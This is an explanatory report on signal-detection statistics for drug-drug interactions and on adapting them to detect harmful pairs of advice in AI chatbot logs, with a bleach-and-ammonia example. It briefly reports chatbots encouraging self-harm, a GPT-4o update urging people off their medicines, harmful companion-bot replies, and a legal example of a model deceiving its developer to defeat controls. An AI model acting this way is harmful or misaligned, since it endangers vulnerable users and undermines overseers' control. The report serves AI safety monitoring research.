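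Because of mistakes like these, agencies use the statistics only to decide which reports to read. Reviewers then check whether the reaction is already known and look in the case descriptions for the timing, the patient's history and other possible causes.

### Other methods for pairs

Several other methods use the same four groups of reports. The last column shows the result of each method for the cerivastatin pair, using the WHO counts.

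| Method | Calculation | Signal if | Cerivastatin and gemfibrozil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ω | log2[(n111 + 0.5) / (E111 + 0.5)] | Ω025 above 0 | 1.38: signal |
| Chi-square | (n111 − E111 − 0.5) / √E111 | above 2 | 35: signal |
| Additive model | f11 − f10 − f01 + f00 | above 0 | 0.47: signal |
| Multiplicative model | o11·o00 / (o10·o01) | above 1 | 0.21: no signal |
| Combination risk ratio | PRR of the pair / larger PRR of the two drugs | above 2 | 1.45: no signal |

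Gosho and colleagues proposed the chi-square method in *Utilization of chi-square statistics for screening adverse drug-drug interactions* (2017). It starts from the same expected count as Ω but doesn't shrink the result. It can flag a single joint report if fewer than about 0.05 were expected. In simulations of rare events, it detected 9% to 29% of interactions, compared with 3% to 24% for Ω.

The additive model is the interaction contrast with reporting rates instead of risks. *Detecting signals of drug–drug interactions in a spontaneous reports database* (Thakrar, Borel Grundschober and Doessegger, 2007) compared it with the multiplicative model on FDA data, counting an interaction as detected only if the result was statistically significant. The additive model detected all four known interactions tested. The multiplicative model clearly detected one, methotrexate with diclofenac, and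 came close to detecting another.

It failed completely on cisapride, a stomach drug, with the antibiotic erythromycin. Both can cause torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. Reports of this event made up 0.24 per 1,000 in the background, 6.2 for cisapride, 2.7 for erythromycin and 22 for the two together. The additive prediction is 8.7, so 22 is a large excess. The multiplicative prediction is about 70. (Thakrar and colleagues give 84, apparently because they rounded the background to 0.2.)

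Neither model raised a signal for any of four pairs with no known interaction. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, since one of the pairs had only 46 entries, none of which recorded the event.

The combination risk ratio compares the pair with the worse of the two drugs. The FDA's method for pairs, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, is similar. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi, 2019) describes it as treating a pair as a signal if the lower end of the pair's interval is above the upper ends of both single-drug intervals. Norén and colleagues object that such comparisons cannot distinguish an interaction from two drugs that each do their own harm. If two drugs each add the same risk, together they will add twice as much as either alone, even without an interaction.

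The comparison can also miss real interactions. The combination risk ratio for cerivastatin and gemfibrozil is only 1.45 because the single-drug figure for cerivastatin includes the reports that also list gemfibrozil.

### How often the methods detect an interaction

Nobody knows which drug pairs in real reports truly interact, so Jung and Jung (2024), in *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods*, generated artificial databases in which they set whether the two drugs interacted. Each database had 10 million reports with neither drug, 100,000 with each drug alone and 10,000 with both. They ran every scenario 3,000 times and counted how often each method raised a signal.

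When the joint reporting rate was higher than the additive rule predicts, detection depended mostly on the number of joint reports of the event.

| Average joint reports of the event | Ω | Chi-square | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1.8 | 7–10% | 12–21% | under 1% | 1–4% |
| 6 to 9 | 29–58% | 28–58% | 11–49% | 3–76% |
| 51 to 81 | 99–100% | 98–100% | 97–100% | 3–100% |

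*Share of runs in which each method detected the interaction. The ranges cover four scenarios with different single-drug effects.*

So with half a dozen reports, Ω missed the interaction at least about as often as it found it. Its true performance at the smallest counts is probably worse than these results suggest, because Jung and Jung added one report to every joint count to avoid zeros. An average of 1.5 reports is therefore an average of 0.5 plus the added one, and the extra report makes a signal more likely.

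When the excess risks exactly added, Ω raised a false alarm in at most 5.5% of runs and the chi-square method in at most 6.6%. Ω appeared to do much worse when the two drugs' effects exactly multiplied, raising alarms in up to 18.8% of runs. Jung and Jung count these as false positives because there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale.

Whether they are errors depends on whether the baseline is multiplicative or additive. In the scenario with the 18.8% rate, the event made up 0.01875% of reports with neither drug, 0.03% and 0.05% with one drug, and 0.08% with both. The multiplicative prediction is 0.03 × 0.05 / 0.01875 = 0.08%, which equals the joint rate. The additive prediction is 0.03 + 0.05 − 0.01875 = 0.06125%, and the joint rate is about 31% higher. Ω measures departures from the additive rule, so it detected a real departure in these runs.

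One of the simulation scenarios meant to test detection has the same situation under the opposite label. Its four rates were 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.04% and 0.08%, which also multiply exactly, since 0.02 × 0.04 / 0.01 = 0.08. Ω raised a signal in 34.8% of those runs, and Jung and Jung count every one of those signals as a success. The multiplicative model raised a signal in 2.6% of them, and in 2.7% when all four rates were ten times as high. By that model's own rule there was no interaction to find, so its low detection rates in the table above are not failures by that rule. An agency that cares about the number of extra patients harmed should treat both scenarios as interactions.

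The simulated data are easier to analyze than real data in other ways too. Few real drug pairs have 10,000 joint reports, and the simulated reports had no *reporting biases*, such as the surge in reports that can follow publicity about a drug.

Jung and Jung also applied the methods to 1.1 million Korean reports. Ω detected one of two known interactions, domperidone with amiodarone, based on 4 cases of a heart-rhythm disturbance in 18 reports listing both drugs. It missed the other, potassium chloride with spironolactone, which together can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels. High potassium made up 5% of the reports listing both drugs but 10% of those listing spironolactone without potassium chloride. Doctors who know about an interaction may avoid the pair or watch the patient closely, so even a well-known interaction can produce few reports of harm.

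Ω also flagged aspirin with polystyrene sulfonate for high potassium, and Jung and Jung list the pair as a suspected interaction. But polystyrene sulfonate treats high potassium, so many of these patients probably took it because they already had high potassium. This is called *confounding*, and it isn't evidence that the drugs interact.

### No agreed standard

Analysts still don't agree on which method to use or how many methods must raise a signal. Ji, Gong and colleagues (2025) state in *Detection of Clinically Significant Drug-Drug Interactions in Fatal Torsades de Pointes* that no de facto standard exists. They required agreement among Ω, the chi-square method, the additive model and the combination risk ratio. In *Assessing the risk of adverse drug events from combining aromatase inhibitors*, Fan, Sun and Li (2026) also required four methods to agree, but used the multiplicative model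 instead of the combination risk ratio. They found 51 signals in their study of breast cancer drugs.

A rule that requires every method in a set to agree flags a drug pair only if the pair passes the strictest method. Both rules would have rejected cerivastatin with gemfibrozil, because the pair fails the combination risk ratio in one set and the multiplicative model in the other.

Agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, since they all use the same reports. Ji and colleagues studied 4,230 drug pairs with at least three reports of torsades de pointes. Ω flagged 2,236 of them, and requiring a signal from the other three methods as well removed only 78, leaving 2,158. Ω and the chi-square method, which use the same expected count, agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement). The additive model flagged 3,296 pairs, partly because Ji and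 colleagues counted any value above zero as a signal, however uncertain.

Ji and colleagues checked how many of the 2,158 pairs were already known by looking them up in two drug-interaction databases that doctors use. Only 241 were in at least one database, including 105 in both. Another 38 pairs were in both databases but raised no signal with any of the four methods. One of these was amiodarone with sotalol, two heart drugs that each carry a known risk of torsades.

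We can't tell from these figures how accurate the methods are. The roughly 1,900 unlisted pairs may include new discoveries, but many probably appear because patients with torsades often take several drugs, and a third drug may be responsible. Ji and colleagues take the 38 missed pairs as evidence that not every combination of such drugs causes torsades. Alternatively, the methods may have missed these pairs because each drug already has so many torsades reports of its own that the expected count for the pair is very high. The reference databases also often disagree with each other, so comparing the methods' results against them is an uncertain test.

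Some published accuracy figures measure how well one formula reproduces another's results, rather than how well it detects real interactions. Noguchi and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95.6% for the additive model and 65.5% for the multiplicative model, but the "true" interactions in their test were pairs that the combination risk ratio had flagged.

Other recent studies use a single method, or one main method with additions. *Exploratory assessment of bleeding risk associated with concurrent use of Anti-VEGF agents* (2026) uses only Ω for its drug pairs, and describes it as the method the Uppsala Monitoring Centre recommends. *Analysis of hemorrhagic transformation and intracerebral hemorrhage under combination therapy with alteplase* (2025) reports both Ω and the additive model.

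*The toxicity profile and temporal dynamics* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses Ω as its main test for two cancer drugs and adds its own exploratory rules. One rule labels an event "supra-additive" if the pair's ROR is at least 50% higher than the larger single-drug ROR. This rule can apply the label even when the pair's ROR is below the additive prediction. For example, if each drug alone had an ROR of 4, the additive prediction for the pair would be about 4 + 4 − 1 = 7, but a pair with an ROR of 6 would qualify.

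Papers use the symbol Ω for different measures. *Mining and analysis of drug-induced shock adverse reactions* (2025) uses it for a shrunken odds ratio with a threshold of 1 instead of 0. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* (Awadallah, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the multiplicative ratio and runs Norén's measure as a check.

Awadallah and colleagues used an additive and a multiplicative measure to study two drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The drugs appeared together in 353 of 4.6 million reports. The researchers used each measure to classify 79 kinds of event as more common than expected, less common or neither, and the two measures agreed on only 47. Pneumonia was more common than expected by both measures. Sepsis matched the multiplicative prediction (a ratio of 0.89, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.47) but exceeded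 the additive one.

The choice of background reports also affected the results. Cytokine release syndrome, a severe immune reaction, had a multiplicative ratio of 0.15 when the background was the whole database. Most of those reports concern people without cancer, in whom the reaction is rare, so the rule predicted that 56% of the joint reports would mention it, but only 16% did. When Awadallah and colleagues limited the background to other myeloma patients, the ratio rose to 1.03 and the combination no longer appeared protective. For pneumonia, the same change raised the ratio from 1.50 to 3.59.

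Awadallah and colleagues had also chosen in advance four events that the drug pair should not affect, as a test for false alarms. Two were too rare to analyse. The other two gave statistically significant ratios of 2.59 for nausea and 0.42 for fatigue. The researchers conclude that the ratios partly reflect how people report events, which makes the ratio of 1.50 for pneumonia hard to interpret.

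## Can the same methods work on AI usage logs and incident reports?

The calculations work almost unchanged on AI usage logs, but public incident reports are too few and too vague to support them. The main difficulty with logs is confounding, because people who make dangerous requests may also receive particular combinations of advice.

### From drugs to components

Each element of a drug-safety database has a rough counterpart in model outputs.

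| Drug safety | Model outputs | Bathroom example |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Component type | "recommends a bleach cleaner" |
| Patient | Conversation | one person's exchange about cleaning a bathroom |
| Report | Flagged output | an answer that a user, reviewer or automatic filter marked as harmful |
| Adverse event | Harm outcome | breathing trouble within a day |

The mapping is still a proposal. The closest AI work is on finding harmed groups of people rather than harmful pairs of components. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) develops a way to identify systemic harms from individual reports. Dai and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical bank whose algorithm refuses loans to financially healthy Black applicants at a higher rate.

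Logs have a clear advantage over drug reports because a stored response contains every sentence the person received, while a doctor may forget to list a drug such as gemfibrozil. However, those sentences are unlabeled, so the analyst needs a classifier, usually another AI model, to identify the components in each response.

Harm is harder to observe in usage logs, because a log ends with the conversation and someone who coughs after cleaning the bathroom may never tell the chatbot. Harm would therefore usually be measured by a judge's verdict that the response was dangerous, not by a count of injuries.

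### Why the denominator matters

A developer's log includes the harmless responses, so an analyst can calculate all four risks. AI incident reports, like drug reports, include only the harms.

Without a denominator, incident counts can be misleading about even the direction of a trend in risk. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) studied US conversations in which people sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, rose sixfold, from two for 2024 to 12 for 2025. They estimate that the chatbot responded in one of these harmful ways in about 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024 and about 4 million of 12 million in 2025, so the risk per conversation fell from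 about 60% to 33%.

These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Even so, 12 entries is a tiny fraction of about 4 million conversations.

### What developers' logs hold

The largest logs are easily big enough to study common pairs. Mengesha and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They put weekly users at roughly 850 million in December 2025, which makes about 1.3 million people a week.

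Outsiders rarely have access to such data. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) explain in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that application developers and the companies hosting the models receive the usage data, while public incident databases rely on public sources. They want governments to help link the two, but users expect privacy and companies don't want to reveal their markets to competitors. Some logs may not be stored centrally, because people can run downloadable models on their own hardware.

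Anthropic's Clio is one attempt to study usage without having people read every chat. According to Dai and colleagues, it sorts a batch of transcripts into clusters of similar conversations, which Claude then labels. This can reveal an unexpected use of the model, but the developer can't calculate the four risks from a cluster labeled "household cleaning" without tagging each response for both components and for harm.

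Summaries can also leak personal details. *CanaryBench* (2026) gives the example of a cluster summary that includes an email address alongside the topic of anxiety medication side effects. It recommends several layers of redaction and suggests considering differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics.

A developer could publish just eight numbers for each pair: the number of responses and the number of harms in each of the four cells. That would reveal far less than transcripts or summaries. But the joint cell may contain so few harms that a little noise could create or remove a signal.

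### What incident databases hold

The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Defining just 100 component types would give 4,950 possible pairs, or about three for every incident. Most incidents would also be irrelevant. Of the 148 added between May and July, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) places only 11 in the group that covers chatbots and risks such as self-harm, violence and dangerous advice.

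The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is larger, with about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. It collects them automatically from news articles and includes hazards that have not harmed anyone. One entry, for example, covers Elon Musk's warnings that AI could cause human extinction. The entries list the type of harm and the general task of the AI system, but not the separate parts of an output. The WHO's drug database had about 39.9 million reports at the end of 2024, after suspected duplicates and some foreign reports were removed, which is roughly 2,000 times as many as the OECD monitor has.

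What counts as one entry also varies. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, notes that some entries in the AI Incident Database describe a single harm and others combine many related harms in one narrative. Of the 12 entries for 2025 that Mengesha and colleagues matched, six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were narratives covering many people.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

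New laws will not fill this gap soon. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued for a system in which both developers and users report AI incidents, and cited the US systems for drugs and vaccines as examples. The reporting duties that followed are much narrower.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to do so, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The National Law Review gives as examples loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and deception by a model that defeats its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk.

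The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires an incident report to include the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. A developer could comply without supplying the model's output. Starting in 2027, the state will publish anonymised summaries, and Johnson (2025) points out that the public won't learn which models were involved.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as applying to a few developers and covering only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law would normally cover an answer about bleach and ammonia that made one reader ill. For now, only developers' own logs could support a search for harmful pairs.

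### A worked example

This invented log contains one million responses, with almost the same risks as the bathroom example.

| Components in the response | Responses | Harms | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 980,000 | 980 | 0.10% |
| First only | 9,900 | 30 | 0.30% |
| Second only | 9,900 | 20 | 0.20% |
| Both | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |

1. If the excess risks add, the joint risk should be 0.303 + 0.202 − 0.100 = 0.405%.
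2. Among 200 joint responses, that predicts about 0.81 harms. The log contains four.
3. Ω, the shrunken logarithm of observed over expected harms, is log2(4.5 / 1.31) = 1.78.
4. The short formula for the lower limit gives 1.78 − 1.41 = 0.37. This is above zero, so the pair is a signal.

If the judge had found three joint harms instead of four, Ω would be 1.42 and its lower limit −0.21, so changing a single verdict would remove the signal.

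It is even more fragile than the short formula suggests. *Propensity score‐adjusted three‐component mixture model for drug‐drug interaction data mining* sets out the exact limit from the gamma distribution, which is only 0.04 with four harms.

The calculation is simpler than for drug reports because the analyst can add the risks directly instead of using odds. The analyst also does not have to assume that the two components leave other kinds of harm unchanged.

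### Duplicate and dependent reports

The four harms count as four pieces of evidence only if they are independent. If one person pressed "regenerate" four times and received nearly the same dangerous answer each time, the four log entries amount to one event. Counting them as one reduces Ω to about 0.2, and there is no longer a signal.

Lawsuits have caused the same problem in drug data. In *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (2025), Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues found 886 reports in the WHO database that linked the cancer drug docetaxel to anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, where they expected 101. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss and emotional distress. The likely source was a single court case. After they removed every report with that combination, 67 remained, fewer than the 97 expected.

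News-based AI databases contain many repeats. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in the OECD monitor that matched their self-harm question for 2025. Removing duplicates and general narratives left three individual cases.

In a log, the analyst can count each user once per pair and remove automated traffic, such as a developer's own safety tests. This is harder when one person has several accounts, or when thousands of people copy the same prompt from a website.

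### Miscoded components and harms

Small tagging errors can badly distort the joint cell because it is much smaller than the others. Suppose the classifier wrongly tags 1% of the responses that contain only one component as containing both, for example by mistaking "never use ammonia here" for a recommendation. This moves 198 responses into the joint cell, which nearly doubles its size and lowers the measured joint risk from 2.0% to about 1.1%.

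An analyst can also mistake the reason someone was exposed to something for a result of the exposure. Fusaroli and colleagues found 1,707 reports that linked lanadelumab with hereditary angioedema, an inherited swelling disorder, though they expected only 0.6. Doctors prescribe lanadelumab only for that disorder, so the reports had listed the reason for treatment as a side effect. Similarly, someone might tell a chatbot that they have already mixed two cleaners and are coughing. The answer will probably mention both products, and a classifier could wrongly count the cough as harm that the answer caused.

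Whether a signal appears also depends on how broadly the harm is defined. Tisagenlecleucel, a cancer treatment, can raise the risk of infection by weakening the immune system. A search for the exact term "respiratory tract infection" found three reports where two were expected, too few for a signal. A search for all infections found 659 where 304 were expected. For efalizumab, the broad category of nerve damage showed no signal, but a specific form of it did, with 10 reports where two were expected.

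An analyst of model outputs could likewise miss a pair by defining the harm too narrowly, as only "chlorine gas exposure", or too broadly, as every kind of bad advice. Trying several definitions helps, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Masking

A well-known cause of harm can hide a less obvious one. Statins are involved in 43% of the rhabdomyolysis reports in the WHO database, which inflates the apparent background rate of rhabdomyolysis. By 2003, the database had 15 reports of it with the antidepressant venlafaxine, against an expected 23. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin cases, there were 14 reports against an expected six, and the signal would have appeared in 2003 instead of 2010.

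The worked example can lose its signal in the same way. Suppose a third component, such as faulty medical advice, causes another 5,000 harms among responses that recommend neither cleaner. The background risk rises from 0.10% to 0.61%, which is higher than the risk with either cleaner alone. The expected joint risk used to calculate Ω is never below the background risk, so the expected number of joint harms rises from 0.81 to 1.22. The lower limit of Ω drops to −0.03, although nothing about the cleaners has changed.

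The interaction contrast would instead be too high, rising from 1.6 to 2.1 points. Repeating the analysis without responses that contain the notorious component would correct both measures, as would comparing the cleaners only with other cleaning advice.

### Publicity

Publicity can create a signal without any change in risk. Up to 1998, the WHO database contained one report linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. In 1999, it received 42, compared with the 0.4 that Fusaroli and colleagues calculate would have been expected. The increase was due to a fraudulent study, since retracted, and the media attention that followed.

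AI incident databases are especially prone to this bias because they depend on what journalists report and what editors decide to research. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that election coverage prompted a deliberate search through older local news, and warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

Incident counts from media reports can correlate only weakly with counts from compulsory reports. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the monthly totals of these reports with those of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports. The correlation was only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays raised it to 0.20 at most.

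Public attention can still be useful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after about a week, when users posted examples of it encouraging people to stop taking their medicines. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem was widespread and easy to share. A dangerous pair that affects a few hundred people might never attract such attention.

A developer can avoid much of this bias in a log by having a judge check a random sample of responses, whether or not anyone complained. But a news story can also change what people ask. After reading about bleach and ammonia, some people will ask chatbots about the pair to see how they respond.

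### Confounding by the request

Drug analysts call it *confounding by indication* when the reason for taking a drug also affects the risk of harm. Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of ischaemic stroke with insulin, compared with 114 expected. But people take insulin for diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. The excess disappeared among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, with 81 reports of stroke with insulin compared with 166 expected.

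For a chatbot, the user's request corresponds to the diagnosis. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika, a companion chatbot, with simulated users. The share of Replika's supportive or mirroring replies that were harmful varied widely with what the user had said: 71.8% after the user expressed an intention to do something risky, 22.2% after the user disclosed a risk, and 13.8% after the user expressed a harmful belief.

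This can produce a false interaction. In an invented example, harm follows 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of risky ones, whatever the response contains. A risky request might come from someone who has decided to use all their cleaning products at once, and such people often receive advice about both products.

| Components in the response | Share of risky requests | Overall risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
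| Neither | 0% | 0.100% |
| First only | 2% | 0.198% |
| Second only | 2% | 0.198% |
| Both | 40% | 2.060% |

The apparent interaction contrast is 2.060 − 0.198 − 0.198 + 0.100 = 1.76 percentage points. The true contrast is zero, because neither component affects anyone.

Ω doesn't help. In 200 joint responses, we would expect about four harms, while the additive rule predicts 0.6. Ω would then be about 2.0, with a lower limit of 0.6 by the short formula. This signal is stronger than the one in the worked example, where we assumed that the components did cause the harm.

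Confounding can also hide a danger. Finasteride, which doctors mostly prescribe to men, showed no clear signal for breast cancer in the whole WHO database, with 59 reports against 47 expected. Among men alone, there were 47 reports against one expected. Similarly, if a chatbot recommends two risky products together only to people who seem knowledgeable, the pair could look safer than it would be for everyone else.

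A third component can also confound a pair. Reports seemed to link hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, to coughing until Fusaroli and colleagues excluded patients who were also taking ACE inhibitors, which are known to cause coughs. Similarly, answers that recommend both cleaners may be longer and more likely to include some other dangerous suggestion.

### Stratifying by request, and its limits

The usual remedy is to *stratify*, or compare the four cells separately for each kind of request. In the invented case, the risk among ordinary requests is 0.1% in every cell, so the contrast is zero. Stratifying can also reveal an interaction that affects only some people. In the WHO data, for instance, the antibiotic ceftriaxone showed a signal for hepatitis among patients aged 75 and over, but not overall.

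Even in this simple case, stratifying cannot give r00 for risky requests, because no risky request in the log received a response with neither component. If the analyst used the 0.1% from ordinary requests instead, the additive prediction would be 5 + 5 − 0.1 = 9.9%, and the actual rate of 5% would make the pair look protective.

Stratifying also requires the analyst to recognise risky requests. If a classifier mislabelled half of them as ordinary, the contrast among requests labelled ordinary would still be about 1.1 percentage points, so most of the false interaction would remain.

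Such errors are likely because people often reveal what they want gradually. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) tracked the details of requests across conversations. When the final message was substantive, 50.5% of those details in commercial data and 45.2% in PRISM, a research data set, appeared only in earlier turns. A classifier that reads only the last message would miss them.

Reading the whole conversation may not be enough either. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), two Claude models met support workers' standards in 68–97% of conversations when signs of distress appeared close together, and in 59–87% when the signs were scattered. The gap was larger for the other four models. The study tested replies rather than classifiers, but a classifier also has to combine scattered signs.

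Choosing the wrong groups can create a new bias. The cancer drug pembrolizumab is known to harm the heart, and the WHO database had 359 reports of heart failure with it, compared with 152 expected. When Fusaroli and colleagues kept only serious reports, the signal disappeared, with 261 reports compared with 291 expected. Heart failure and cancer each make a report count as serious, so the restriction removed mild reports about other drugs much more often than mild reports about pembrolizumab. An analyst who studied only conversations that a safety filter had escalated would risk the same *collider bias*, because the components and the harm can both trigger the filter. Stratifying by what the user wrote before the response is safer.

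Finally, splitting the data further leaves fewer cases in each group. The 200 joint responses divide into 120 ordinary and 80 risky ones, and ten equal groups would have only 20 each.

### From a signal to an experiment

In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to perform better disproportionality analyses*, Fusaroli compares a signal to a fire alarm, which can go off without a fire. Reading the cases can matter more than the statistics. The WHO database had slightly fewer reports than expected of skin reactions to light in people taking the asthma drug montelukast, but analysts identified a signal from 16 well-documented cases. In two of these, the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they took it again.

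Reading transcripts may show that a flagged answer was a warning, or that one person produced all the harms. It can't show what would have happened if the model had answered the same request with only one of the components.

A developer can test this directly, which drug regulators can rarely do. For each request, the developer can randomly choose which components to include in the response and have a judge assess the result without sending it to any user. Because the request doesn't influence which components appear, even risks that no classifier would detect are balanced, on average, across the four cells.

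## How can a controlled experiment measure the interaction?

A developer can measure the interaction directly by preparing four versions of the answer to one request and comparing how often each leads to harm. This is a *factorial experiment*, which tests every combination of its factors being present or absent. For the bathroom advice, it could run as follows.

1. Choose the requests. The analyst collects, say, 200 questions about cleaning bathrooms before seeing any results. If the result should describe ordinary use, the questions need to be a random sample of real ones.
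2. Write the four versions. For each request, one answer recommends neither cleaner, one only the bleach, one only the ammonia, and one both. The rest of the answer stays the same, word for word.
3. Assign the versions at random. Different raters judge the four versions of a request, because a rater who saw all four could guess the purpose. Random assignment also prevents the strictest rater from receiving most of the joint answers. An AI judge can assess all four versions if each one goes into a new conversation.
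4. Hide the condition. Raters see a request and an answer, with no label to show which version it is.
5. Calculate the contrast. Harm scores 1 and no harm scores 0. The analyst calculates the interaction contrast for each request from its four scores, then averages the contrasts over all requests.
6. Calculate an interval that treats each request as one unit.

The last step matters because repeated verdicts on one request are not independent. Suppose the contrast is 1 for 20 out of 100 requests and 0 for the other 80. The average is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 28. If the judge repeats every verdict ten times and gives the same answer each time, an analyst who treats the results as 1,000 separate requests would get an interval from 17.5 to 22.5, although the repeats added no information about the average. A *cluster bootstrap* avoids this error by drawing whole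 requests at random, with replacement, keeping all the verdicts on each one, and recalculating the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

The reported size of an interaction also depends on how it is defined and coded. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, explain that the statistician Frank Yates defined the interaction as half the contrast. A regression gives the full contrast if it codes absence as 0 and presence as 1, but a quarter of it if it uses −1 and +1. A contrast of 1.6 points could therefore be reported as an interaction of 1.6, 0.8 or 0.4.

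### What "alone" means

The effect of a component alone is its effect when the other component is absent. With the invented rates from earlier, the bleach recommendation alone adds 0.2 points. Factorial studies often report a *main effect* instead, which averages a component's effects with and without the other one. The main effect of the bleach recommendation is 1.0 point, which differs from both its effect alone (0.2) and its effect when the other component is present (1.8).

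Medical researchers sometimes treat the two quantities as equal by assuming there is no interaction. Walwyn and colleagues give the example of ISIS-2, in which 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The assumption let the investigators use every patient to estimate the effect of each drug. Researchers can't make that assumption in an experiment on pairs of components, because they are trying to measure the interaction.

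The analyst also has to decide what to put in place of an absent component. There are at least three options for the ammonia sentence.

| Change | What the comparison shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | what happens if a filter removes the sentence | the answer gets shorter, and the reader still has a dirty mirror |
| Replace it with a neutral sentence of equal length | the effect of the advice, apart from the length of the answer | the new sentence may not be neutral |
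| Replace it with safer advice, such as a damp cloth | what happens if the model gives better advice | the new advice has effects of its own |

The three options can give different contrasts. After deletion, some readers may clean the mirror with whatever is in the cupboard, including ammonia, so the "bleach only" risk could be higher than it would be with the damp-cloth text. A developer who plans to install a filter should therefore test deletion. For a more general question, neutral text seems the better main comparison, with deletion as a check.

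Neutral text is hard to write. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to pad scientific claims without changing their meaning. The padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which added a claim that was not in the evidence. In 67.4% of the first batch of 46, a majority of the human annotators thought the padding had changed what the sentence claimed. Three rewordings of the instructions did not solve the problem, but an automatic check for a fixed list of phrases reduced the share to 10.9%. In a cleaning answer, a filler such as "as professionals know" might make readers more likely to follow the remaining advice.

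### When editing changes the risk

An AI editor often changes more than the analyst asks for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, and found that it also corrected typos. They studied reward models, which score the quality of a model's answers, but the same problem would arise with a judge of harm.

Suppose the editor tidies every answer the first time it handles it, and the tidier wording lowers the risk by 0.3 points. If the answer with both products is the untouched original and the other three are edited copies, the contrast becomes

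r11 − (r10 − 0.3) − (r01 − 0.3) + (r00 − 0.3)

This is 0.3 points higher than the true contrast, so a pair with no interaction would look super-additive. If the editor had tidied all four versions, the changes would cancel.

Reber and colleagues use this kind of cancellation. They rewrite a text to change the attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back, and compare the two rewrites instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing originals with rewrites made the opening vowel appear to lower the reward model's score, because rewriting had removed the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gave the correct result, an effect near zero.

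For the bathroom answers, the editor would do the equivalent by removing a product from the joint answer and then putting it back. The proof for *RATE* assumes that the side effects of rewriting do not interact with the attribute under study. This assumption is strong here because tidier text might make a dangerous pair of instructions easier to follow. The experiment would then measure the contrast for tidy answers, which may differ from the contrast for the originals. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for calibrating AI judges, also depends on imperfect rewrites. It concludes that checks should keep unintended changes small relative to the intended one, but need not remove every error.

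An analyst can check the versions by showing people pairs of them and asking what differs. The analyst can also write the two product sentences by hand and insert them into a fixed text. This avoids AI rewriting but may produce less natural answers.

### Choosing how to measure harm

Experts can recognise that bleach and ammonia form a toxic gas, but their time is expensive, and human raters do not always agree. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, three annotators labelled 478 edited claims, and pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time on average.

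AI judges are inexpensive enough to read every version many times, but they can miss small, important changes, and the four versions differ by only a sentence or two. Chen and colleagues tested seven AI judges on whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The judges kept the same verdict for 94.5% of edits that left the meaning unchanged, but changed their verdict for only 31.9% of edits that human annotators agreed had made the claim go further. They changed it for 21% of edits that removed a hedge and 38% of edits that removed a condition. Judges of harm may do better or worse, but a safety warning is often a condition of this kind, such as "only if the window is open".

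Both kinds of rater assess the answer, but harm depends on what the reader does with it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomised study of people who used AI models to assess medical problems. The models did well on their own, but people who used them were no better than a control group at judging how urgent a case was, and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible answers per interaction, and people chose poorly among them. Similarly, a judge may assume that a reader follows both cleaning recommendations when many readers would follow only one.

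Researchers can't ethically let people mix the two cleaners. They could instead ask people which products they would use, in what order and how soon. They would then explain the danger. People might not do what they say they would, but their answers would show whether they combine the two pieces of advice.

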